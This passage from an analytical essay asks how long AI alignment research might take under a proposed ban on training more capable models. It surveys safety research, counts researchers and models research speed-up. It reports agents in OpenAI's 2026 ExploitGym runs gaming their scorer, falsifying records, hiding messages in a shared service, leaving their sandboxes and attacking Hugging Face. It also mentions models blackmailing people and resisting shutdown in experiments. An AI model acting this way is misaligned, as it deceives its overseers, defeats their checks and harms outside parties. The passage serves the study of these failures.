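- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in the office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

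Until about 2025, most of the work on these problems was object-only research. People trained and tested models, but they supplied the ideas themselves.

### Side effects

Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the world. The simplest version compares the robot's surroundings now with how they were at the start, but a robot with this penalty would also resist changes that people make. A better version compares the surroundings with how they would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can do harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

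*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small simulated worlds for testing such ideas. Two standard learning algorithms maximised the reward they could see and failed wherever that reward left out something the designers cared about. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues had more success by penalising an agent for changing its ability to pursue some other, randomly generated goal. Their agent completed its tasks in a fairly complex game and avoided many side effects without being told what to protect. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes another method, inverse reward design, as able to avoid side effects "to some degree", which is a fair summary of the period's results.

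Developers of language models don't appear to have relied on these penalties. Their models' training text contains enough information about what people dislike, such as broken vases, to remove much of the original difficulty, but a model trained on it can still do damage. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists escapes from test environments and faked results among them. The count isn't enough to calculate a rate, but the incidents show that the problem now occurs on real computers as well as in toy worlds.

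### Reward hacking and the Hugging Face incident

In 2016 developers could usually correct reward hacking without much harm. Amodei and colleagues expected it to get worse as agents became more capable, and thought a full solution would be very difficult. The defences they suggested included keeping the agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), away from the system that scores it, and setting trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that reveal an agent willing to exploit them.

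In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a secret string. According to Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*, OpenAI later found that 198 of the tasks were practically impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but all of them could download software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, one agent began writing messages in the names of Artifactory's directories on 8 July. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

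Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation. They had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce a flag without solving the task. Two of them then read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had got its flag. OpenAI had never built that check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it. The investigators found that 96 agents had falsified their own records.

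About 700 agents also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mint's account of OpenAI's report, they were looking for solutions to the tasks. The outside investigators concluded that the agents were seeking the scorer's source code to learn how to fool it. Some agents set trip wires of their own to find out how the scorer worked.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been through OpenAI's usual alignment training. The other was an internal research model that, as far as the investigators understood, had not been built to misbehave. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Some expressed ethical hesitation, but it very rarely stopped them. Earlier training had probably contributed, since it had rewarded an agent for copying a hidden reference version of a piece of software that the agent was supposed to recreate.

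OpenAI's remedies, listed in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, include better-isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and more computing power for monitoring the agents' written reasoning. These measures make cheating harder and easier to notice, but they don't make agents less inclined to cheat. OpenAI also promised stricter alignment requirements, but it would need a training method that can meet them. After ten years, people can explain reward hacking well and contain it with restrictions and extra computing power, but they can't reliably train a capable agent not to do it.

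### Scalable oversight

People have solved one part of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments in which an agent would see its reward in only a tenth of its attempts and have to learn nearly as fast as usual. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and four others showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict the answers. The agent then learned from those predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Developers have since used versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train most chatbots.

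Training on human feedback works when a person can tell which of two results is better. Theorists who study debate are working on cases where people can't tell, and the Hugging Face investigation was one of these. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who reported it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), had six days in total at OpenAI. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person almost 200 hours, without reading any of the agents' reasoning. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

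Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators' admission that they were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis. Wijk told reporters that the larger problem was credulity. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysing it. The investigators needed AI partly because they had so little time, whereas during a ban people could spend a year reading the same records.

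### Safe exploration and distributional shift

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Amodei and colleagues asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Language models have learned mostly from text, so they start with a good idea of what is dangerous. But developers now also train them by trial and error on long computer tasks, which has brought the problem back.

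One proposal from 2016 was to let agents explore in simulation, where they can do no harm, but this only works if they can't get out of the simulation. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs were leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by the end of the month they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet.

Distributional shift was the problem of systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions without detecting the failure. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings often makes mistakes in a noisy room and still gives them high confidence scores. With chatbots, the best-known version is the jailbreak, a prompt unlike those in training that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that such prompts are still fairly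 easy to write. They take developers' failure to prevent jailbreaks, a much easier problem than aligning a superintelligence, as a sign that developers will not align one in time.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. When the agents tuned a method on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. When they tuned it on three to five different tests, the leading method for every kind of misbehaviour also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, the kind of training that preceded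 the Hugging Face attack.

### Reading a network's internals

Developers can apply all of these fixes without knowing what a network computes. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and a safety argument about a particular system would be much stronger if they succeeded.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied a network that classifies images. They found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, and traced its connections back to the neurons that detect windows and wheels. They called such a group of connected parts a circuit. Other neurons, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, were harder to understand. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

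Circuits in language models took a lot of work to find. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, a model released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified 26 components that together do this one task.

Sparse autoencoders were meant to deal with superposition. Each is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many with a clear meaning, such as legal language or DNA sequences. In 2024 they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge. This was a real advance on superposition because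 it showed that people can find concepts inside a large model and that these concepts affect what the model does.

But the dictionaries were incomplete. When OpenAI built one for GPT-4 in 2024 and replaced some of the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. In 2025 Anthropic traced how a model answers multi-step questions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represents Texas and then Austin. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

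Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the dictionaries were useful in practice. In March 2025 it reported that they were worse at spotting harmful requests in unfamiliar settings than a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's activity trained to detect one thing. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. In December the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They would now choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and use the simplest method that works.

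Results from 2026 fit these more modest aims by providing useful tools for managing known problems. In January, Google DeepMind researchers described probes that detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models. Earlier probes had often failed on long inputs, so the researchers redesigned them. The methods against jailbreaks in the study by Chen and colleagues combined extra training with an edit to the "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that Andy Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusals in 2024.

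A safety argument needs evidence that a model contains no dangerous hidden plan or motive, which is harder to get. Researchers can't get it from an incomplete dictionary of features, because the dangerous part may be among the missing entries. Scher and colleagues concede that people can sometimes find and activate individual features, but still describe the deeper workings of these models as effectively opaque.

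### What 28 researchers produced in a day

This record doesn't show clearly how much people achieve for a given amount of effort. Chen and colleagues made one of the few controlled measurements. They recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. Each researcher was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours to propose a training method. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten kinds.

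Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained a small model with it three times, and scored the result on several tests. For each test they calculated

*fraction closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)*

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, calculated by multiplying *n* fractions together and taking the *n*th root. Fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of only 0.17. A model scores zero overall if it fails to improve on just one test, or if training has clearly damaged its general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

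The AI agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, every human idea damaged the model's general abilities or failed to score above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the agents could test a method, read the score and try again, while the people never saw a result and so could not revise their ideas. The best of the agents' roughly 150 scored attempts also looks better than it is, since the highest of many noisy scores usually owes something to luck. The recruits may also not have been the strongest people in the field. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose the tests, AI find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

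The study therefore can't show what people could do in thirty years. If every idea took the full eight hours, the work totaled 240 hours, or six weeks for one person, and included no experiments. The study does suggest that experienced researchers are poor at predicting which method will work. People working without AI would have to run many experiments, and Chen and colleagues say the time this takes people already limits progress.

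The agents also depended on earlier human work. Of their methods against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% built on an approach researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' literature review in a single trial, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. People also designed the tests. Chen and colleagues chose kinds of misbehaviour that could already be measured and excluded problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, for which nobody has a reliable score to improve.

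### What MIRI's draft would permit

Most of these experiments would be legal under MIRI's draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it on site and it uses only methods from an approved list |
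| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| More than 10²³ on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Developers often assume that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text and uses about twenty tokens per weight. On those assumptions, anyone could train a new model with up to about 9 billion weights without permission, and inspectors could approve one with up to about 90 billion.

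Alignment experiments are often much smaller. Chen and colleagues allowed each method about half an hour on one chip. At full speed, such a chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each attempt uses at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even 1,600 attempts would total less than 3 × 10²¹ and need no approval. Much interpretability work only involves running an existing model. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the 10²⁴ limit, and anyone can download many of them.

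The restrictions on research could cause more trouble, because a method can make a model both safer and more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety. In 2022 OpenAI used it on a model with 1.3 billion weights, and people preferred that model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A treaty official could reasonably have banned the method as a dramatic saving in computation.

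A new alignment technique would also not be on the approved list at first, so nobody could use it in a larger run until the technical body added it. If officials decided that a line of work was prohibited, researchers could not publish or teach it either. The draft also provides for auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research, which probably include most alignment laboratories.

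Access could also be a problem. Under the draft's testing rules, governments can't obtain models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, so researchers who wanted to examine the weights of the most advanced models would still depend on the companies that own them.

Researchers could also keep using existing models as assistants, but Scher and colleagues drafted that permission with the models of August 2025 in mind. A year later, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, using only training data that Sonnet 5 wrote. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. To allow this kind of work, an inspector would need a way to stop people from using the same system to make models more capable.

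### Whether existing models are enough

MIRI thinks researchers would have plenty to study. *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims there is now enough information "to occupy researchers for decades". In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users, and people still don't know exactly why. They also can't fully explain why, in experiments, later models have blackmailed people or resisted shutdown.

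The history of interpretability research supports this claim. Wang and colleagues were still making basic discoveries about GPT-2 three years after its release, and researchers understand newer models less well. But having enough material to study for decades does not mean researchers could solve alignment with it. The same supplement calls the current way of building AI a dead end for alignment. MIRI expects people to learn from existing models what the warning signs mean and how intelligence works, and then to build a superintelligence in some other way.

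The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks a pause for alignment research would achieve little. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes his criticism of AI 2040, a plan that includes such a pause. Decker argues that alignment research consists of fixing particular faults, and that people won't find anything deep without contact with the systems themselves. He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers discovered metal fatigue, required inspections, and moved on to the next problem. Engineers don't study how to stop flying saucers from crashing, but if somebody invents one, they will test it and fix its faults in the same way.

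Recent events partly support him. If a ban had begun in 2020, researchers would never have seen 1,200 agents organise themselves, because the models of that year could not do it. But Amodei and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that agents might tamper with the machinery that scores them. Newer systems have provided a vivid example of that problem, but they have not yet led to a solution.

Alexander replies with a story in which Decker falls into Hell, where slow and rather stupid demons enslave him and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. They plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies superhuman strength. When he asks how they will prevent a revolt, they say that beating has always worked and that they will deal with new problems as they come up. Alexander asks whether this would work on Decker. Presumably it wouldn't, since Decker would behave well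 until his copies were strong enough to win.

Unlike faulty aircraft, the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their records. Alexander argues that developers encourage this behaviour when they reward success on impossible tasks and punish only the cheating they detect. He places AI systems somewhere between people and aeroplanes. He mentions research suggesting that bad habits from this kind of training don't immediately spread to different situations, which makes the incident slightly weaker evidence for his view.

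Alexander's story is a good answer to the idea that developers can fix each fault as it appears, but it also shows a problem with trying to solve alignment by experimenting on existing models during a ban. If an AI system would behave differently once it was strong enough to win, people could test weaker systems for thirty years and get the wrong answer. The demons could have watched the obedient Decker for just as long without learning what his copies would do. They would have had a better chance if they could read his mind, so the prospects for this research depend heavily on whether interpretability can advance beyond its present tools.

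## How many researchers there are and whether more would shorten the time

Small groups did most of the theoretical work described so far. A ban would give such groups more time, and governments could also fund more of them. Whether more researchers would find a solution sooner depends on how many already work on the problem and how much of the work they can do in parallel.

### Counting people

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work on technical AI safety, putting the number at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he listed 70 organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and their publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. Based on curves he fitted to the years since 2010, the number of people has grown by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%.

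The growth rate is uncertain because McAleese assumes that each organisation has had its present size since it was founded. His count therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Inflated early numbers make growth look slower than it was. However, the doubling since 2022 overstates growth, because the newer list includes organisations that the older one missed. The organisations in the 2025 table that already existed in 2022 add up to about 390 people for that year. Starting from 390, the field grew by about 16% a year, compared with 26% if it started from 300. The assumption about size also inflates the 390, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

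The total may also be too low. McAleese's revisions had consistently raised his figures for past years, and a commenter estimated from this that he was probably still missing a third to a half of the field, which would put the true number in 2025 between 900 and 1,200. The list leaves out academics who work on safety without calling their group a safety group, and a researcher in the field said that many Chinese groups were missing. Counts can also be too high. One reader who checked the non-technical staff in the earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, cut their number from 93 to about 55.

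Very few of these people work on theory. McAleese's 2025 table lists 12, or 2% of the field: two at CORAL (Kosoy's group), five at Dovetail Research, one at Orthogonal and four at ARC. Two years earlier the count would have been 22, because the table includes ten people at MIRI until 2024, when it lists MIRI's technical work as closed. So theory seems to have shrunk while the rest of the field grew.

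McAleese's table misses theorists who work alone or in mixed groups. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives guesses at the number of people in each line of research, based on about two hours' work per line. The guesses for corrigibility, natural abstractions, heuristic arguments and five other theoretical lines add up to between 14 and 73 people. This sum counts some people more than once, but it leaves out agent foundations, for which the review gives no figure. By comparison, Arb Research thinks more than 500 people, mostly at companies, work in some sense on adjusting the behaviour of current models.

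Estimates of how many researchers are trying to align a superintelligence vary widely. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, listed ARC, one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered researchers at universities or working independently. They wrote the list after meeting someone who assumed that most of the safety community did this work. A reply put the number doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred. It included research on supervising models, on how honesty carries over to new situations, and on interpretability, on the grounds that lessons from this research will probably still apply to stronger systems.

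The two sides mostly agree about what researchers are working on, but disagree about whether methods that work on today's models will also work on a superintelligence. Those who expect the methods to work count several hundred people as working on the problem, while those who expect them to fail count only a few dozen.

### Counting papers

Conference papers are easier to count than researchers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts, in order to measure how often safety research deals with harm to Black people. Another project used a similar method on three of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

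| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of all papers | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The totals depend on the definition of safety. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put general work on reliability in a separate class. An earlier project included reliability and found more safety papers. Counts for the small categories are especially uncertain. Silva found 11 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, while the earlier project found 55 across fewer conferences but two more years.

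Both counts show the same steep rise, much steeper than the rise in the number of people in the field. Safety papers at the three conferences increased about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's estimate of the field's size only doubled. Most of the extra papers came from outside the field he was counting. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the project could retrieve had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Thousands of machine-learning researchers are evidently willing to work on something related to safety, at least when the subject is popular.

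Researchers mostly don't choose theory. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 papers in Silva, while only 37 are on agent foundations. The other project found 27 out of 2,328. These figures understate theorists' output, because theorists often publish online instead of at conferences. Even so, a larger field doesn't seem to automatically produce many more people working on the 2014 problems.

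### Whether researchers stack

Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, thinks that adding researchers would save little time. He says that researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time, and that the strongest alignment researchers don't seem to stack. Each new researcher who can lead starts a new direction. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes don't help each other, adding Wentworth speeds up neither, and Kosoy's work overlaps with none of theirs.

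Soares explains this by the very large space of possible approaches, in which most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. People with a useful intuition are rare, and any two of them are unlikely to have the same one. A leader can sometimes find one or two people who see things similarly, as Kosoy did with Appel. Soares thinks a leader with such partners and good practical support might go about twice as fast. He says he tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to work in one direction, but failed, though he accepts that others might succeed.

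In Soares's toy model, every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. He admits that real approaches would take different amounts of time, so extra people would save some time on average, but he expects the saving to be small.

Every approach works in the toy model, so it leaves out the main benefit of having many. Suppose instead that each has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. Ten approaches give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred give a chance of more than 99%. Extra researchers would then make a solution within 30 years far more likely, even if they didn't shorten the 30 years. The real gain would be smaller, because people trained in the same small community may share mistakes, so their approaches wouldn't be fully independent.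 But somebody planning a decades-long ban should care about the chance of success at least as much as about speed.

The record partly supports Soares. MIRI's agenda, Kosoy's theory and ARC's work on heuristic arguments developed largely separately. Work on concepts is an exception. Arb Research's natural abstractions category includes papers by Wentworth and Lorell, by Sam Eisenstat, and by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, along with an essay by Demski. Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Demski all came from MIRI's programme, so two lines of research that began separately now at least share a subject.

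Researchers who run experiments seem to build on each other's work more easily than theorists do. In interpretability, one team described superposition, others built sparse autoencoders to deal with it, and others tested those and found them disappointing, all within a few years. A student can join such a project and be useful in months because the question and the tools already exist. Soares thinks young fields normally begin with lone founders, followed by larger generations, so theorists might also build on each other's work once they had a result worth following.

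### Whether anyone has tried

Some researchers reply that nobody has yet made a serious attempt, so the slow progress proves little. One of them, discussing whether people could solve alignment in a hundred years, said that deep technical problems are usually solved by an exceptional genius, a large group, or both. Alignment theory has had a handful of very able people. He thought that 144 researchers as able as Garrabrant, a dozen at each of a dozen universities, would at least resemble the effort behind other fields that made significant progress within a decade. He added that not every field with that many people succeeds.

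He was replying to a participant who believed that people had already tried adding researchers, with poor results. The participant estimated that the number of people working on something called alignment had grown about a hundredfold, and thought most of the newcomers had avoided the central problem, either by studying what is easy to measure or by becoming confident in a solution with obvious holes. The participant expects most simple ways of adding people to work no better.

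The small share of theory papers fits that account. But the newcomers arrived while AI companies were offering high salaries for work on current models and many people expected dangerous AI within a few years. Young researchers therefore had little reason to begin a 20-year project in mathematics. A ban would remove both influences, so the past decade is a poor guide to what the next hundred recruits would choose. Nobody has tried hiring 144 theorists, so the hundredfold expansion is evidence only against hiring people without regard to what they will study.

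People also disagree about how the work divides up. One reply to McAleese's count compared alignment with the Human Genome Project, which by a rough estimate employed 3,000 researchers at about 20 large centres. Those centres could work in parallel because each sequenced its own stretch of DNA using the same method. Alignment has no agreed method yet, and somebody would have to find one before 3,000 people could share the work.

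### The part that has to happen in order

Serial time is calendar time that extra researchers can't shorten, because each step needs the one before. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the same limit for machines with many processors. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in order, and *N* times as many workers share the rest perfectly, the time falls from *T* to

*T × (s + (1 − s)/N)*

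Suppose today's field would need 60 years to solve alignment, and a quarter of that is serial. A field ten times as large would need 19.5 years, and one a hundred times as large would need 15.5. If only a twentieth is serial, those times fall to 8.7 and 3.6 years. The serial fraction therefore matters more than the headcount once the field is fairly large. A reader asked Soares whether anybody had tried to estimate the serial fraction, and nobody offered a figure.

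Some steps in alignment theory were clearly serial. For example, the analysis of what logical induction lacks for an updateless agent came nine years after logical induction itself. But much of that delay was probably because the few people who could do the work had many other things to do, and a larger group might have taken the next step in a year or two. We can't tell from publication dates how much of the time the problem required and how much passed because nobody was available.

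### What the arithmetic gives

Economists who study innovation often assume that a year's progress is proportional to

*L^λ*

where *L* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. With λ = 0.5, they make only 41% more, and it takes four times as many to double the pace. With λ = 0, extra people achieve nothing. The usual reason for choosing a value below 1 is that people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts.

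Suppose 600 people work for 20 years. They put in 12,000 researcher-years. If the field starts at 600 and grows by 20% a year, it has about 19,000 people in the last year and puts in about 112,000 researcher-years, which is 9.3 times as many. To compare progress, one adds up *L^λ* for each year:

| λ | Progress of the growing field in 20 years, compared with the constant field | Years the growing field needs to match 20 years of the constant field |
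|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 times | about 9 |
| 0.75 | 4.9 times | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | about 12 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 times | about 14 |
| 0 | the same | 20 |

Nobody has measured λ for alignment, but for a task of this size, steady growth saves between eight and eleven years for any λ from 0.5 to 1. The last column varies so little because this kind of growth adds most researchers late. More than 60% of the 112,000 researcher-years fall in the last five years, when a field with a high λ has already caught up.

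The formula overstates how much crash programmes could speed up the work, since for any λ above 0 it implies that enough people could finish the job in a week. Amdahl's formula is more realistic about this limit, but it assumes that workers share the parallel part without any duplication. Real research presumably involves both duplicated work and steps that can't be done in parallel.

Ideas may also get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared progress in several technologies with the number of people working on them. The chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of its chips as it had in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

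If alignment followed that pattern, the growing field with λ = 0.5 would make about 1.5 times the progress in the table's baseline, instead of 2.7. If the field stayed at 600 people, each year would add about 5% less progress than the year before. The total would approach 19.3 years' worth of work at the original pace, so the field would never complete a task that needed 20.

That is probably too pessimistic for alignment. Bloom and his colleagues measured progress in percentages, so each doubling of chip density counts the same even though later doublings add far more transistors. They also studied mature technologies, whereas alignment is a young field, where early results can make later ones easier. A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that a researcher achieves more in a year in the 2020s than in the 1900s, because results spread faster and tools are better. He adds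 that alignment experiments need few resources and that the best people have an outsized effect. However, some of the best new tools are AI systems, which a strict ban on AI help would rule out.

### Whether a ban would enlarge the field

A ban on frontier training would leave many capable people without their usual work. A rough guess from 2023 was that the world had 100,000 or more machine-learning researchers. According to Arb Research, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. If 10,000 people moved into alignment at once, the field would have almost 18 times as many people as in 2025. With λ = 0.5, it would make 4.2 times as much progress a year.

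These people would mainly know how to train and test large networks. They could contribute a good deal to interpretability and to experiments on existing models, which MIRI's draft would permit. Few could start proving theorems about logical counterfactuals, and many would prefer to build other kinds of software.

The number of supervisors would also limit the expansion. According to an April 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, several times the number of technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025. But employers reported a shortage of senior people who could guide the newcomers, and mainly hired those who could already work alone. More fellowships wouldn't fix this soon, because a beginner needs years to become a supervisor.

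A ban could also shrink the field. Companies pay for much of the present work because they want models they can sell. MIRI's draft would let them keep selling existing models, so they would still want to prevent jailbreaks, but they would have much less reason to pay for research on aligning systems they were forbidden to build. Philanthropic money is concentrated in one foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Authors thanked it in 120 safety papers at the three large conferences and thanked the next philanthropic funder in ten. If the foundation decided that a ban had made the problem less urgent, many small groups would struggle.

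Interest might also fade. The share of safety papers rose most sharply after chatbots became popular, which suggests that researchers respond to systems they can see improving. After ten years of a successful ban, superintelligence could seem like a remote danger that an earlier generation had dealt with.

If the field lost 10% of its researchers every year, after 20 years it would have put in 56% fewer researcher-years than a field of constant size. With λ = 0.5, it would have made 37% less progress. The loss of progress is smaller because, when λ is below 1, progress changes less than proportionally with the number of researchers, whether the field grows or shrinks. If Soares is right that adding researchers hardly speeds up the work, a ban could still succeed despite a large fall in numbers, as long as the few people with promising approaches kept their jobs.

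Governments could prevent the decline by paying for the research. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs about €1.2 billion a year. Assuming a researcher costs €200,000 a year, the same budget would support 6,000 people, ten times McAleese's figure for 2025. The sum is small compared with what the companies now spend on AI, but a legislature would have to renew it for decades without getting a product in return.

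A long ban with secure funding would also allow time to train more supervisors. If 20 people were able to lead theoretical research, and every leader, including the new ones, trained another every five years, there would be 80 leaders after ten years and 1,280 after thirty. People who expect superintelligence within five years have little reason to spend that time training a new leader. A ban would give them a reason if they expected it to last.

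## How long comparable problems took in mathematics and science

We can estimate how much work alignment needs from how long people took to solve similar problems in the past. We can't get this estimate from a count of researchers alone. But the sample of past problems is biased, because people tend to remember problems that were unusually hard or that somebody eventually solved. It also isn't obvious which past problems are similar to alignment.

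### How long conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a proposed mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Conjectures are easy to study because the dates when people posed and resolved them are usually on record. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence relevant to AI, compiled these dates for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports the results, updated in 2020.

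The estimate also uses conjectures that are still open. If 200 conjectures reached the age of ten unsolved and people solved two of them in the following year, 99% survived that year. Multiplying these yearly survival rates gives the fraction still open at any age. The result is close to an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after somebody posed them. The chance that people resolve one within *t* years is therefore

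*1 − 2^(−t/117)*

For 30 years, 2^(−30/117) is 0.84, so the chance is 16%.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. In its simplest model, conjectures are resolved at a constant rate of 1% a year, giving a half-life of 69 years. The chance that a conjecture is resolved within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/100), or 26% for 30 years. Hisano and Sornette warned that the data were too poor for a firm conclusion, partly because the number of mathematicians has grown so much.

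Both estimates can be checked against the 23 unsolved problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900. Nobody knew then which ones would be solved, so his list can't favour solved problems as a later list might. Two are too vague to judge whether they have been solved. The table compares the other 21 with the two formulas.

| Years after the problem was posed | Chance with a 117-year half-life | Chance at 1% a year | Hilbert's 21 problems fully resolved |
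|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 18% | 1 or 2 (5–10%) |
| 30 | 16% | 26% | 2 to 4 (10–19%) |
| 50 | 26% | 39% | 4 or 5 (19–24%) |

The ranges come from two problems whose dates depend on how the problems are interpreted, and the count excludes five whose solutions mathematicians dispute. By 2000, people had fully resolved nine of the 21 problems, or 43%, close to the 45% that the 117-year half-life would predict. The samples probably overlap, since some of Hilbert's problems are also famous conjectures, but his list clearly fits the slower estimate better.

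A problem can be resolved without producing the result people hoped for, and at least three of those nine answers were negative. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure that determines whether any equation of a certain type has whole-number solutions, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. A similar impossibility proof about alignment would settle the question but leave the ban in place.

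### What the conjecture data leave out

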